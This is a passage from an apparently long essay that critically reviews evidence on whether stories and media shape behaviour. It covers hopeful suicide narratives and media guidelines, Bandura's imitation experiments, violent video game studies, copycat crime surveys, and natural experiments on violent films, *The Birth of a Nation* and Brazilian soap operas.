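The main analysis covered the 569 participants in six trials of personal stories who were more vulnerable at the start. The difference in suicidal thinking was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.04. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given a hopeful story had less suicidal thinking than about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Among all participants in the six trials, the difference was only −0.06 and could easily have been chance. Accounts by experts or peers who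 were not describing their own recovery seemed to help less. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

It makes sense that the benefit appeared among vulnerable people, because those with few suicidal thoughts have little room to improve. However, the team originally planned to report results for people at each level of vulnerability, and made the vulnerable group its main analysis only after registering the study. They disclosed the change and justified it reasonably, but it put the focus on the group with the clearest result.

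Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe the benefit as lasting up to four weeks, but the evidence for that duration is weak. Three of the six trials measured suicidal thoughts immediately after the story, and two measured them a week later. The only trial with a four-week measurement, an Australian study of a three-hour documentary for men, found almost no difference (−0.02). Together, the trials support a small improvement on the same day, which may last a week.

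The interval for vulnerable people lies entirely on the side of benefit, so hopeful stories probably don't make them worse on average. Members of the team had run all eight trials, but outsiders graded the risk of bias.

None of the eight trials used a fictional film or a novel. In *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) accept that most of the research is about news, but point out that *Elizabethtown* was not made to prevent suicide and that a film with a clearer message might do more. They describe a more recent Austrian trial in which teenagers watched a 17-year-old talk about finding help. The teenagers' suicidal thoughts decreased and they became more willing to seek help.

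Perhaps the most promising example from the arts is a song by the American rapper Logic, named after the number of a suicide-prevention helpline. Calls to the helpline increased after the song's release, and suicides fell at around the same time. This evidence comes from comparing totals, so it has the same weaknesses as the findings about *13 Reasons Why*. The survey of that series' second season also found some sign of a benefit among people who watched to the end, but they had chosen to finish it and may have differed from those who stopped.

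### What film-makers are asked to do

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance for film-makers in 2019. According to Huseynov, Celik and Qayyum (2025) in *Screened Realities*, the WHO advises them not to show the act or the method and to encourage hope and help-seeking, and it stresses content warnings. Ferguson and Roberge say the WHO also asks for realistic stories told in language that doesn't stigmatise people, and for more stories of resilience.

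The proposed mechanisms explain most of this. Leaving out the method avoids making that method easier for viewers to recall. A character who finds help gives viewers a different model to copy, and an honest portrayal of suicide is less likely to make it look like a solution. Warnings let vulnerable people decide whether to watch, but they help only if those people heed them.

The advice about methods has the best support, mainly from the *Casualty* study and research on news reporting. The advice to show recovery is based on the trials of articles and videos, and on one film experiment with an unclear result.

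Huseynov and colleagues checked eleven films about young people against this kind of advice. None presented suicide as a solution, but none showed anyone intervening in a way that might have prevented it. Three were much more intense than the rest and carried no warning about their intensity. The researchers included only films with a scene of a suicide or an attempt, so the sample doesn't represent cinema as a whole. A film in which someone gets help in time would usually not have qualified.

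### Do guidelines work?

Journalists have had guidelines for much longer. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared reporting or suicides before and after guidelines came out.

Reporting improved, and the share of articles that left out the method was 1.33 times as high afterwards (95% interval 1.15 to 1.53). If 60% had left it out before, about 80% would afterwards. Articles were also more likely to give accurate information about suicide and its prevention (1.56 times) and less likely to reduce a death to a single cause (1.16 times). The evidence of improvement on the other ten recommendations was unclear. All the studies compared earlier with later periods, so some of the change may reflect a general shift in how people talk about mental illness.

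Only three studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their pooled rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, so the guidelines may have prevented many deaths or none. Austria had the largest fall, especially in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. This is plausible, since leaving out a method seems unlikely to cause deaths, but the interval doesn't rule out an 11% increase.

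Any benefit from guidelines may be too small to detect in national totals. Suppose that reports of one celebrity's suicide each year raise the suicide rate by 13%, the middle of the range given earlier, for two months. That adds about 2% to the annual total. Guidelines that removed the entire effect would lower the total by only that much, which is far too little for these three studies to detect.

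The problem is worse for fiction, and death records are unlikely to show whether advice to film-makers saves lives. Even the 94 extra deaths that one team attributed to *13 Reasons Why* were only about 1% of the suicides among Americans aged 10 to 64 in those three months, and few series attract so large an audience.

The advice can still be reasonable without such proof. Film-makers can follow some of it with very little loss to the film, since a scene rarely needs enough detail to teach anyone a method. Unlike journalists, they can also decide whether the character lives. But the evidence doesn't justify asking every story to end in recovery, or using films about suicide as treatment.

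A better experiment would use two versions of one film that differed only in their endings. Researchers would need to recruit several hundred vulnerable viewers, have clinicians on hand, and question the viewers again a month later. Studios sometimes film alternative endings, so the material would not be hard to make.

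## Does violent entertainment make people more aggressive?

Bandura's theory that people learn by watching others, which researchers now use to explain imitated suicides, came out of experiments on aggression. Psychologists can study aggression far more directly than suicide, because it is common and they can ethically provoke mild forms of it in a laboratory.

In 1961 Bandura and two colleagues had young children watch an adult attack a Bobo doll, an inflatable figure that bounces back up when hit. Other children watched a calm adult or no adult. The children then went to a different room, without the adult, where they could play with a similar doll. According to Simply Psychology's *Bandura’s Bobo Doll Experiment on Social Learning*, those who had watched the attack were significantly more aggressive, and boys who had watched a man attack the doll copied him the most.

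Two years later the team tested the effect of films. According to the teaching site Themantic Education, Bandura expected a model to have less influence the further it was from reality. Average aggression scores were 83 after a live adult, 92 after a filmed adult and 99 after a cartoon character, against 54 for children who saw no model. The prediction failed for aggression as a whole, although the children copied the cartoon's particular acts less. In an extract on the course website Alison, Bandura calls the cartoon a "somewhat weaker teacher but an equally effective disinhibitor", meaning that it loosened the children's restraint just as much. This is some of the best early evidence that an obviously invented character can affect behaviour.

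### Learning an act and performing it

The 1965 experiment is more relevant to stories. Children saw one of three versions of a film in which an adult attacked the doll. The adult was rewarded in one version, punished in another, and faced no consequences in the third. When left alone with a doll, the children who had seen the adult punished imitated the attack less than the other two groups.

Bandura then offered the children stickers and juice for every act they could reproduce. UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a university teaching page, describes how the difference between the groups disappeared. Macmillan's *IMITATING THE ACTIONS OF OTHERS*, a textbook account, says that nearly all the children could now imitate what they had seen. The children who saw the punishment had therefore learned the attack as well as the others, but had not performed it until they had a reason to.

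This suggests that punishing a villain in the last chapter changes what readers are inclined to do more than what they learn. That inclination could change again if they later enter a setting that rewards cruelty. A story that glamorizes cruelty may teach readers no more than one that condemns it, but it removes a reason to hold back. A story may have this effect even without glamorizing cruelty, since children who saw the adult suffer no consequences also imitated more than those who saw the punishment. Presenting an American Psychological Association (APA) resolution to a US Senate committee, the psychologist Elizabeth Carll (2006) similarly said that violence without realistic consequences teaches children that it works, whereas seeing pain and suffering can inhibit aggression.

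But a Bobo doll is a toy made for hitting, and it can't be hurt. Some of the children may have taken the film as a demonstration of how to play with it. The experiments show that children can learn an act from one viewing and that what happens to the model affects whether they perform it, but not that a film can make a child want to hurt someone.

### The campaign against comics

American comics publishers had adopted rules in 1954 that fit Bandura's distinction between learning and performance well. Their Comics Code, which History Matters reproduces, required that "in every instance good shall triumph over evil" and forbade making criminals glamorous. Those rules concerned performance. Another rule, against showing the unique details and methods of a crime, concerned learning, as does the World Health Organization's advice to film-makers not to show a method of suicide.

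The campaign behind the Code relied on much worse evidence. Its best-known figure, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, used case studies of young patients in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) to argue that comics caused delinquency. The book helped prompt Senate hearings that year, and publishers adopted the Code to defend themselves.

Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared his case notes with the book and reported in 2012 that he had altered the evidence. The University of Illinois news bureau reports that Wertham divided the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what appeared to be five boys. It also reports that he blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, and left out her reading disability, her gang membership and the fact that she had run away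 from home. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley's conclusion that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

Even honest case notes would have proved little, because more than 90% of all American children read comics at the time.

In the real transcript, Carlisle did say that a comic called *Crime Must Pay the Penalty* had been instructive about burglary and hold-ups. Judging by the title, its criminals presumably came to a bad end, but he learned from them anyway. He also said that films helped a lot, which Wertham left out. Learning how to commit a burglary is different from wanting to, and Carlisle was already in a gang.

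### From a violent game to a violent habit

The most influential modern theory is the general aggression model, developed by the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman. According to the model, a violent scene makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily in the short term, so someone who has just watched a fight may be readier to take a bump in a corridor as an insult. With repeated exposure, a person rehearses hostile interpretations and responses until they become automatic, and eventually becomes more aggressive in general. *Violent video games exposure and aggression* lists personality development as one of the model's two main systems. The claim that exposure changes a person's disposition is much stronger than Bandura's results support.

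Most experiments test only short-term effects, and most recent ones use video games. Hollingdale and Greitemeyer (2014), in *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, randomly assigned 101 people to play a violent or a neutral game, online or offline. They then measured aggression by how much chilli sauce each person chose to serve someone who supposedly disliked spicy food. Those who had played the violent game chose to serve more.

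In the most common laboratory test of aggression, volunteers believe they are competing with someone to react faster, and they choose how loud a blast of noise the loser will hear. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) reports that researchers have used the test in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 ways. They might count the average volume, the first blast, the length of the blasts or some combination. If a researcher could choose among ten unrelated scores, chance alone would make at least one statistically significant 40% of the time. Scores from the same test are related, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the 5% that researchers usually accept.

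It's also unclear what such tests measure. A volunteer who turns up the volume may be hostile, competitive or just curious. The APA's media psychology division (Division 46) describes such acts as relatively minor aggression and says its members disagree about the effects of media violence. If volunteers do act more aggressively after a violent game, the violence may not be the cause. Przybylski and Weinstein point out that some games frustrate players by making them feel incompetent, so a hard game could make people irritable even if it isn't violent.

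Publication bias also affects these experiments. Przybylski and Weinstein describe a reanalysis in which Hilgard and colleagues found that the bias was particularly strong among the studies earlier reviewers had considered the best.

Few experimenters have tested the claim about habits directly, because doing so means controlling what people play for weeks. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, had adults play *Grand Theft Auto V*, a non-violent game or no game for two months. Tests of aggression, empathy and much else showed no significant changes. This is good evidence against a large effect on adults, but the trial was too small to detect the slight effects that surveys of children suggest.

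### Following children over time

Longitudinal studies, which question the same children at least twice, are the main evidence for a lasting effect. They don't assign anyone a game, so they have to deal with the possibility that aggressive children choose violent games. Researchers usually do this by taking account of how aggressive each child was at the start:

$$A_2 = bA_1 + \beta V_1 + cX + e$$

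$A_1$ and $A_2$ are a child's aggression at the start and at the end, $V_1$ is violent game play at the start, $X$ stands for other characteristics such as sex or family background, and $e$ is the part of $A_2$ the equation doesn't predict. Researchers measure everything in standard deviations, the typical distance of a child from the average. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a child who plays one standard deviation more than average should end up a tenth of a standard deviation more aggressive than an otherwise similar child with average play.

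*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 such studies of more than 17,000 young people, with follow-ups of three months to four years. After adjustment for earlier aggression, the link between violent game play and later physical aggression had a $\beta$ of 0.106 (95% interval 0.078 to 0.134), which fell to 0.078 (0.053 to 0.102) with every available control. The researchers found no publication bias. Scientific American reported that Hull designed the analysis to answer the sceptics. Dartmouth, the researchers' own university, called those sceptics "a vocal minority" in its press release, *Children’s Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018).

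One of the sceptics was Christopher Ferguson, the psychologist who also doubted that *13 Reasons Why* caused suicides. In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (2020), Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson combined 28 samples totalling about 21,000 young people, including studies that Prescott and colleagues had missed or that had come out since. They registered most of their plan in advance. The average effect was 0.059 (0.034 to 0.084), and they found no publication bias either.

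The two intervals overlap, so the teams disagree much less about the average than about whether such a small number reflects an effect of games at all. Drummond and colleagues decided beforehand to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful effect. They admit that this threshold is debatable and say that one reviewer wanted it at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2.

Their better argument is that flaws in surveys can easily produce correlations this small. Suppose a thousand teenagers rate their own gaming and aggression, which are actually unrelated. If ten of them, as a joke, give answers three standard deviations above average on both questions, the survey will show a correlation of about 0.08. Adjusting for earlier aggression removes part of this problem, because teenagers who exaggerate every year also start with high scores.

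Better studies found smaller effects, as would be expected if flaws like this were responsible. The average effect was 0.113 in studies that used an unstandardised measure of aggression and 0.026 in those that used a standardised one. It was also smaller when someone other than the player had rated the games. In the ten studies that followed at least three of six good practices, the average was 0.012 (−0.010 to 0.034), indistinguishable from zero. Longer follow-ups produced slightly smaller effects, although the general aggression model predicts that the effect builds up over time.

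This is the strongest evidence on the sceptics' side, but it isn't decisive. The analysis of those ten studies was exploratory, so its cut-off was not part of the registered plan. Preregistration counted as one of the good practices, and Ferguson had led both preregistered studies, neither of which found an effect. Some of the better measures were clinical questionnaires, which are designed to detect serious problems and might miss a child who has only started pushing people more.

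Supporters of an effect reply that we shouldn't expect every study to detect a small effect. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* makes this argument, which is fair. A study needs about 1,200 children to detect a correlation of 0.08 four times out of five, and most of these studies had fewer. A run of null results from small studies is therefore roughly what we would expect whether the effect is weak or absent.

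### A thousand British teenagers

Przybylski and Weinstein published their study as a registered report to avoid choosing measures after seeing the data. The journal accepted their plan before they collected any. They asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they had played most in the past month, and for how long. A coder looked up each game's official violence rating, and carers rated the teenagers' behaviour. Among the boys, 68% had played at least one violent game, as had 49% of the girls.

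The correlation between violent play and aggressive behaviour was 0.08. After Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for sex and for how aggressive the teenagers said they generally were, it was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.10. They concluded that violent play did not meaningfully predict aggression.

That second adjustment probably went too far. If violent games affect behaviour by making people more aggressive in general, as Anderson and Bushman theorise, then comparing only teenagers who are equally aggressive in general would hide most of the effect. Leaving the adjustment out could exaggerate the effect, because aggressive teenagers may prefer violent games. A survey done once can't separate these two explanations, so 0.01 may understate the effect and 0.08 may overstate it. The interval also includes the 0.078 that Prescott and colleagues found. The study does rule out the much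 larger correlation of about 0.21 from earlier surveys, which it was designed to test.

Przybylski and Weinstein also gave an example of how misleading results arise. Teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time on games tended to be more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.25. The researchers had asked about this only as a check, but they remark that they might have made it the centre of the paper if they had not registered a plan.

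Researchers can also get records of playing time from games companies instead of relying on players' memories. Johannes (2022) did this and found virtually no link between time spent on the games and later aggressive feelings, though this doesn't show whether playing affects aggressive behaviour.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the differences in aggression between people, because that share is the square of the correlation. The rest is down to other things, such as temperament, family, friends and chance.

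Children can also be divided into a half who play more violent games and a half who play fewer. If the two halves were equally aggressive, 50% of each would be more aggressive than the typical child. The table shows the percentages that the published estimates imply if each estimate is treated as an ordinary correlation between two bell-shaped measures.

| Estimate | Size | Differences accounted for | Above typical aggression: heavier players | Above typical aggression: lighter players |
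|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues, fewest controls | 0.106 | 1.1% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Prescott and colleagues, all controls | 0.078 | 0.6% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 0.059 | 0.3% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| Drummond and colleagues, better studies | 0.012 | 0.01% | 50.4% | 49.6% |

Even on the highest estimate, knowing which games a child plays tells a parent almost nothing about how aggressive that child will be.

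A small average shift can still matter for rare behaviour. Suppose that only the most aggressive one in 1,000 teenagers commits a serious assault. If heavy play raised aggression across a group by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 1.4 in 1,000 would pass the same threshold, an increase of 40%. This is why some researchers take tiny correlations seriously. But the calculation assumes that games cause the shift and that it is the same size for the most aggressive teenagers as for the rest. Researchers can't check this with the longitudinal studies, because at one in 1,000, the 17,000 young people in Prescott and colleagues' analysis would include only about 17 such cases. They therefore have to look for an effect on violence in the crime figures of whole populations.

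### Aggression and violence

The APA took a position close to this in 2020, after reviewing a 2015 resolution that politicians and journalists had cited as proof that games cause mass shootings. It found a small, reliable association between violent games and "aggressive outcomes, such as yelling and pushing" (quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*), but not enough evidence to link the games to violence. According to Gamepur, its task force said that not all aggression is violence.

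The APA said there was insufficient evidence of a causal link between violent games and violent behaviour, but GamesIndustry.biz reported it as saying that there was no such link. NYU Stern's *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) calls the APA's statement reasonable when read carefully, but uses it as an example of scientific announcements that muddle public understanding.

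The APA may also have been too confident about yelling and pushing. Their association with violent games is reliable in that it keeps appearing when researchers pool their studies, but researchers still dispute whether the games cause this behavior. If they do, the effect is probably smaller than 0.1.

### From games to stories

Nearly all of the recent evidence concerns games. Drummond and colleagues' analysis included 28 samples, none of which involved reading novels. Only two mixed games with other violent media, and leaving them out barely changed the average.

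Games should have a stronger effect than novels in one respect, because a player performs the violence and often earns points for it, while a reader only reads about it. If hours of rewarded practice have so little effect on behaviour, reading about a cruel character probably doesn't have much more. But a novel can explain from a character's point of view why they enjoy cruelty, which few shooting games do.

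A more serious problem is that the long-term studies mostly measure the amount of violence, not how a story treats it. Przybylski and Weinstein counted a game as violent if it carried the official European violence badge. The badge doesn't show whether a game rewards violence or depicts the grief it causes, although Bandura's experiment suggests that consequences affect imitation. Researchers have therefore tested the worry about glamorized cruelty much less than the number of studies would suggest.

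A violence label would fit *Macbeth* as well as a game that awards points for killing. About 230 children wrote to Wertham or the Senate subcommittee in the 1950s to defend their comics, and Tilley found that some had raised this problem by asking why adults called Poe and Shakespeare good literature when their work was full of murder too.

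## What do copycat crimes and natural experiments show?

People who blame stories for violence often point to particular crimes. In London in 1840, someone killed Lord William Russell as he slept, and the police arrested François Courvoisier, Russell's valet of five weeks. According to RealClearBooks' *Murder by the Book* (2019), the newspapers could find no obvious motive and decided that W. H. Ainsworth's novel *Jack Sheppard* had prompted the murder, and Courvoisier agreed. The novel, about an eighteenth-century thief who kept escaping from jail, had been the great success of 1839, and London theatres were staging versions of it.

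The link rests on Courvoisier's word. According to Publishers Weekly, he gave a series of confessions while awaiting execution. He said the novel and the play had made him want to live by theft, and that Lord William had caught him stealing and dismissed him, so he killed him later that night. But he kept changing his confession, as New Statesman (2018) points out, and he may have picked up this explanation from the newspapers. If it was true, the novel only gave him the idea of stealing, and he turned to murder after he was caught. Neither the real Jack Sheppard nor the fictional one killed anyone.

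The evidence against Stephen King's *Rage*, a 1977 novel about a school shooting, is even weaker. In December 1997 a 14-year-old in Kentucky shot eight students at his school, killing three, and news reports said he had a copy in his locker. King asked the publisher to take the book out of print. In a 1999 talk that LADbible quotes, he said he couldn't be sure the boy had read it, though it seemed likely. International Business Times' *Stephen King's 'Rage'* counts four teenage gunmen who said they owned copies. King later wrote that the book had not turned them into killers but was a "possible accelerant". Withdrawing it was a reasonable precaution, but King's decision isn't evidence that the book contributed to the shootings.

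As with the deaths blamed on *Werther*, there is no comparison group, so these cases can't show how often a book leads to a crime. The usual defence, that millions read the book and did nothing, doesn't show that it had no effect either. Suppose one teenager in a million would carry out a shooting, and a novel doubled this risk for each of its million teenage readers. It would cause one extra shooting, and 999,998 readers would still shoot nobody.

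A copied detail is better evidence that a story influenced an offender, but the story may have affected only how the offender carried out the crime. EBSCO's *Copycat Crime* describes "mode" copiers, who already intended to commit a crime and took only the method from the media. Petrova (2026), in *How fictional violence shapes the actions of copycat offenders*, reports on a small study led from the University of Huddersfield, in which offenders often mimicked the methods of fictional characters. Because the study started with people who had committed crimes, it can't show how many of them would have committed none without the story. Similarly, when suicides by one method increase but the total doesn't change, a story may have affected only the choice of method.

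### What offenders say

In *Self-reported copycat crime among a population of serious and violent juvenile offenders*, the criminologist Ray Surette reported that about a quarter of the young people in one sample said they had attempted a copycat crime. A later research note, *Estimating The Prevalence of Copycat Crime*, combined ten estimates from a span of 50 years, with just under 1,500 respondents in all. It also found a rate of about one in four, though the estimates varied widely.

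This doesn't mean that a quarter of crimes are copies. If four offenders have each committed 20 crimes, and one of them once copied something from a film, then a quarter of the offenders have attempted a copycat crime, but only one crime in 80 was a copy. Offenders may also have copied real crimes they saw on the news rather than fictional ones. The figures also rely on self-reports, and some offenders may boast, while others may find it convenient to blame a film.

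Copying is less common among people outside prison than among prisoners. For *Copycat crime among non-incarcerated adults*, Surette and Chadee (2020) interviewed 601 people face to face. About one in ten had considered a copycat crime and one in twenty had attempted one. People who commit more crimes have more chances to copy one, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show that copying turns people into offenders. Some respondents may also have been unwilling to admit a crime to an interviewer.

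Surette also surveyed 574 inmates of a large jail in the southern United States, who answered anonymously in writing. Inmates were most likely to report copying if they were younger men who had family and friends involved in crime and considered the media a good source of information about it. Surette concluded that the media act as "a rudder for crime more than as a trigger", according to the University of Central Florida's *Media instructs but doesn't cause criminal behavior*. This fits the cases above, but the survey can't establish it because everyone surveyed was in jail for a suspected or proven crime, and there was no comparison group of people who had seen the same films and stayed out of trouble.

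Outside observers aren't reliable judges of copying either. Surette (2015), in *Journalists do a poor job of correctly identifying copycat crime*, applied a new measure to a sample of supposed copycat crimes and found that fewer than 40% qualified. Similar crimes can follow each other by coincidence, while a real copy may go unnoticed if it happens years later or in another country.

### Violent films and assaults

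In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than people's own choices largely determine when or where people are exposed to something. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, used the fact that violent films draw millions of Americans to the cinema on some weekends and hardly anyone on others. They estimated daily audiences from ticket sales between 1995 and 2004, and sorted films by a website's violence ratings into strongly violent (such as *Hannibal*), mildly violent (*Spider-Man*) and non-violent (*Runaway Bride*). They compared the audiences with about 2.3 million assaults that 1,781 police agencies recorded on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. The records left out the largest cities.

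They fitted this equation:

$$\ln V_t = \beta_v A^v_t + \beta_m A^m_t + \beta_n A^n_t + \gamma X_t + e_t$$

$V_t$ is the number of assaults on day $t$. The three $A$ terms are the audiences, in millions, for strongly violent, mildly violent and non-violent films. $X_t$ stands for other influences, such as the season, and $e_t$ is the part the equation doesn't predict. If $\beta_v$ is −0.01, each extra million people watching a strongly violent film is associated with about 1% fewer assaults.

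After adjusting for the day of the week, the date and holidays, Dahl and DellaVigna found that larger audiences for strongly violent films were associated with fewer assaults. When they adjusted only for the year, each extra million viewers was associated with about 3% more assaults, but audiences are largest in early summer and on holidays, when assaults are also more common.

Weather was the next problem, because rain reduces assaults and sends people to the cinema. The researchers adjusted for weather and major television events. They also replaced each film's actual audience with a prediction based on its audience the following weekend. The prediction was accurate because audiences shrink at a fairly regular rate, and a storm on one Saturday doesn't affect ticket sales a week later.

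The table shows the change in assaults for each extra million viewers. An asterisk marks a change larger than chance would usually produce.

| Time of day | Strongly violent films | Mildly violent films | Non-violent films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to noon | −0.5% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | −1.3%* | −1.1%* | −0.6% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | −1.9%* | −2.1%* | −0.6% |

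Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the evening fall in assaults to violent films drawing potential offenders into the cinema, where they have little opportunity to assault anyone. They suggest that assaults also fell after midnight because people who had spent the evening at the cinema had drunk less. The fall was about 1.5 times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for others, and two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could drink legally, as among those aged 17 to 20.

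Assaults also fell on days when more people rented mildly violent films. People can drink at home, so staying in may reduce assaults as much as staying sober does.

The evening effect is also so large that potential offenders would have to be heavily overrepresented in the audience. A million viewers were about one American in 300. If a trip to the cinema fills half the evening, and viewers were no more violent than anyone else, assaults should fall by about 0.17%. The fall for strongly violent films was 1.3%, so potential offenders would have to be more than seven times as common in the audience as in the population. In a survey of household spending, single men aged 18 to 29 were only about three times as common. Dahl and DellaVigna think that the more violent people within each group make up the difference, which is plausible, but they had no data on it. Potential victims are also safer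 in a cinema, which may explain part of the gap.

These results don't contradict the laboratory experiments, which compare a violent film with a non-violent one instead of with a night out. Dahl and DellaVigna tried to make the laboratory's comparison with their own data. They used the share of young men among people who rated films online as a stand-in for the share of potential offenders in the audience. That share rose 1.718 times as much between non-violent and strongly violent films as between non-violent and mildly violent ones. If only the audience mattered, the night-time effect of strongly violent films should therefore have been

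$$-0.60 + 1.718 \times (-2.05 + 0.60) = -3.09\%$$

The actual figure was −1.92%. The difference of about 1.2 percentage points may be extra violence that the content itself caused, but it could also be due to chance (p = 0.08). Viewers' choice of companions may also explain it. Dahl and DellaVigna suggest that a man might see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a strongly violent one with his drinking friends.

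Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented nearly 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no rise in assaults on the following Monday and Tuesday, or one, two or three weeks later, so the films don't seem to have just delayed the violence.

### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* presents Black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescue white families from them. Ang (2023) studied whether the film led to racist violence. It needed special equipment and an orchestra, so companies took it from town to town for nearly five years. Ang used newspaper advertisements and a trade magazine to find the date of its first showing in each of 621 counties.

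One white man in Indiana reportedly shot a 15-year-old Black student immediately after leaving a screening. On its own, this case has the same weakness as Courvoisier's. To find out whether such violence became more common, Ang compared each county, before and after the film arrived, with other counties in the same state during the same weeks. A statewide wave of racial violence would affect both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them.

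Ang reports that lynchings became about four times as likely in the month after the film arrived. Because lynchings were rare, this was a rise of only 0.11 percentage points in a county's weekly chance of one, or about three extra lynchings across all 621 counties over five weeks. By the standard test, chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed about 6% of the time for lynchings and 30% of the time for race riots.

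Ang also reassigned the film's arrival dates at random 500 times. The rise in lynchings was larger than under the real schedule in two of the random schedules, and the rise in riots was larger in 37. The evidence on lynchings is therefore fairly good for so few events, and the evidence on riots is weaker. Violence did not rise in the same way after *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy that sold even more tickets.

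William Simmons also founded the second Klan six months after the film's premiere, the first having dissolved in the nineteenth century. He advertised for recruits beside the film's showtimes and marched to its Atlanta opening with his followers. Members wore white robes and burned crosses, as the Klansmen do in the film. The original Klan had no standard uniform and, by all historical accounts, never burned crosses. This is unusually clear evidence of imitation, because the new Klan could not have taken these customs from the old one.

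To find out whether the film spread the Klan, Ang had to deal with the possibility that distributors favoured places where the Klan would have flourished anyway. Ang therefore used an instrument, something that affects where a film is shown but should have no other connection with the outcome. The instrument was whether a county already had a cinema in 1914. In its simplest form, the estimate is

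$$\text{effect of the film} = \frac{K_1 - K_0}{S_1 - S_0}$$

Among counties that had a cinema in 1914, $K_1$ is the share with a Klan chapter and $S_1$ is the share that showed the film. $K_0$ and $S_0$ are the same shares among counties without a cinema. In an invented example, 60% of counties with a cinema show the film, against 30% of the others, and 45% later have a chapter, against 25%. The estimate is the 20-point difference in chapters divided by the 30-point difference in showings, which means the film raises the chance of a chapter by about 67 percentage points.

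Ang's own estimate, after adjusting for population, past racial violence and many other factors, was 66 points. The method fails if cinemas and Klan chapters tended to occur in the same counties for some other reason, so Ang looked for signs of this. In Kansas, where the governor had banned the film, counties with early cinemas were not significantly more likely to have a chapter. Cinemas that opened after 1918, around the end of the film's tour, did not predict chapters either.

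These checks are good, but the 66-point estimate is still hard to accept at face value. By 1930, 56% of the counties that had shown the film had at some point had a Klan chapter, against 25% of the others, a gap of only 31 points. Ang argues that this gap understates the film's effect because the records missed some screenings and distributors targeted wealthier places than the Klan did. But the division in the formula also magnifies errors. If having a cinema in the invented example went with a 5-point higher chance of a Klan chapter for reasons other than the film, that would add 17 points to the estimate.

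The strongest criticism came within months from Kaestner (2023), who called the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* and argued that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, said Kaestner finished it too late for Ang to reply in the same issue.

The dates support Kaestner's argument to some extent. The records that Ang used list only five chapters by the end of 1919 and 1,047 by 1925, and most of the growth came after the Klan set up a recruiting department in 1920. But a national recruiting campaign explains when the Klan grew, and Ang's evidence is mainly about where. The campaign and the film could both have mattered, with recruiters doing best where people had already cheered the Klan on screen.

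In *Reconciliation Narratives*, a separate team (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) linked the film's screenings to more patriotic language in newspapers and more discrimination against Black Americans. The two projects began independently, so one researcher's error is less likely to explain all the findings, but they cover the same film on the same tour. The film very probably shaped the new Klan and helped it spread, although nobody knows by how much.

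Ang also finds more hate groups and hate crimes today in counties that showed the film. That claim is harder to test because so much else has happened in those counties in the century since.

### Soap operas and small families

The third natural experiment is about ordinary family life. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied Brazil, where families in evening soap operas were much smaller than real ones. One network, Globo, made nearly all of these programmes, and its signal reached different parts of the country in different years.

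Birth rates were falling throughout Brazil, so a fall after Globo arrived would prove little. The researchers needed to know whether births fell faster where people could receive the signal. Suppose that in a town that gets Globo, births fall from 12 to 10 a year per 100 women, while in a town still waiting for it they fall from 12 to 11. The estimated effect is the extra fall:

$$(10 - 12) - (11 - 12) = -1$$

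La Ferrara and colleagues used census data from 1970 to 1991 and found significantly lower fertility among women in areas that Globo covered. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in their middle or late childbearing years. This suggests women were stopping after fewer children rather than delaying their first.

Globo may have expanded first into places that were already changing quickly, where births would have fallen faster anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues checked for this and report that it does not appear to explain the result. I still think the estimate is less secure than one from a trial, because nobody chose the towns at random.

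La Ferrara and colleagues also had to separate the effect of the soap operas from that of television itself. A new television can change how couples spend their evenings, much as a film changes where young men spend theirs. They therefore looked at the plots and at the names parents gave their children, and concluded that the soap operas had an effect of their own. Ang similarly found that more white boys were named Benjamin, after the hero of *The Birth of a Nation*. Such a name shows that the story reached the parents, but choosing a name is a much smaller decision than having fewer children or joining the Klan.

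### How all three results can be true

The studies cover very different lengths of time. Dahl and DellaVigna measured effects within hours and weeks. They also adjusted for each year, which removes any slow national trend, so if a decade of violent films had gradually made Americans more aggressive, their study would not have shown it. La Ferrara and colleagues covered two decades, long enough for families to change their plans.

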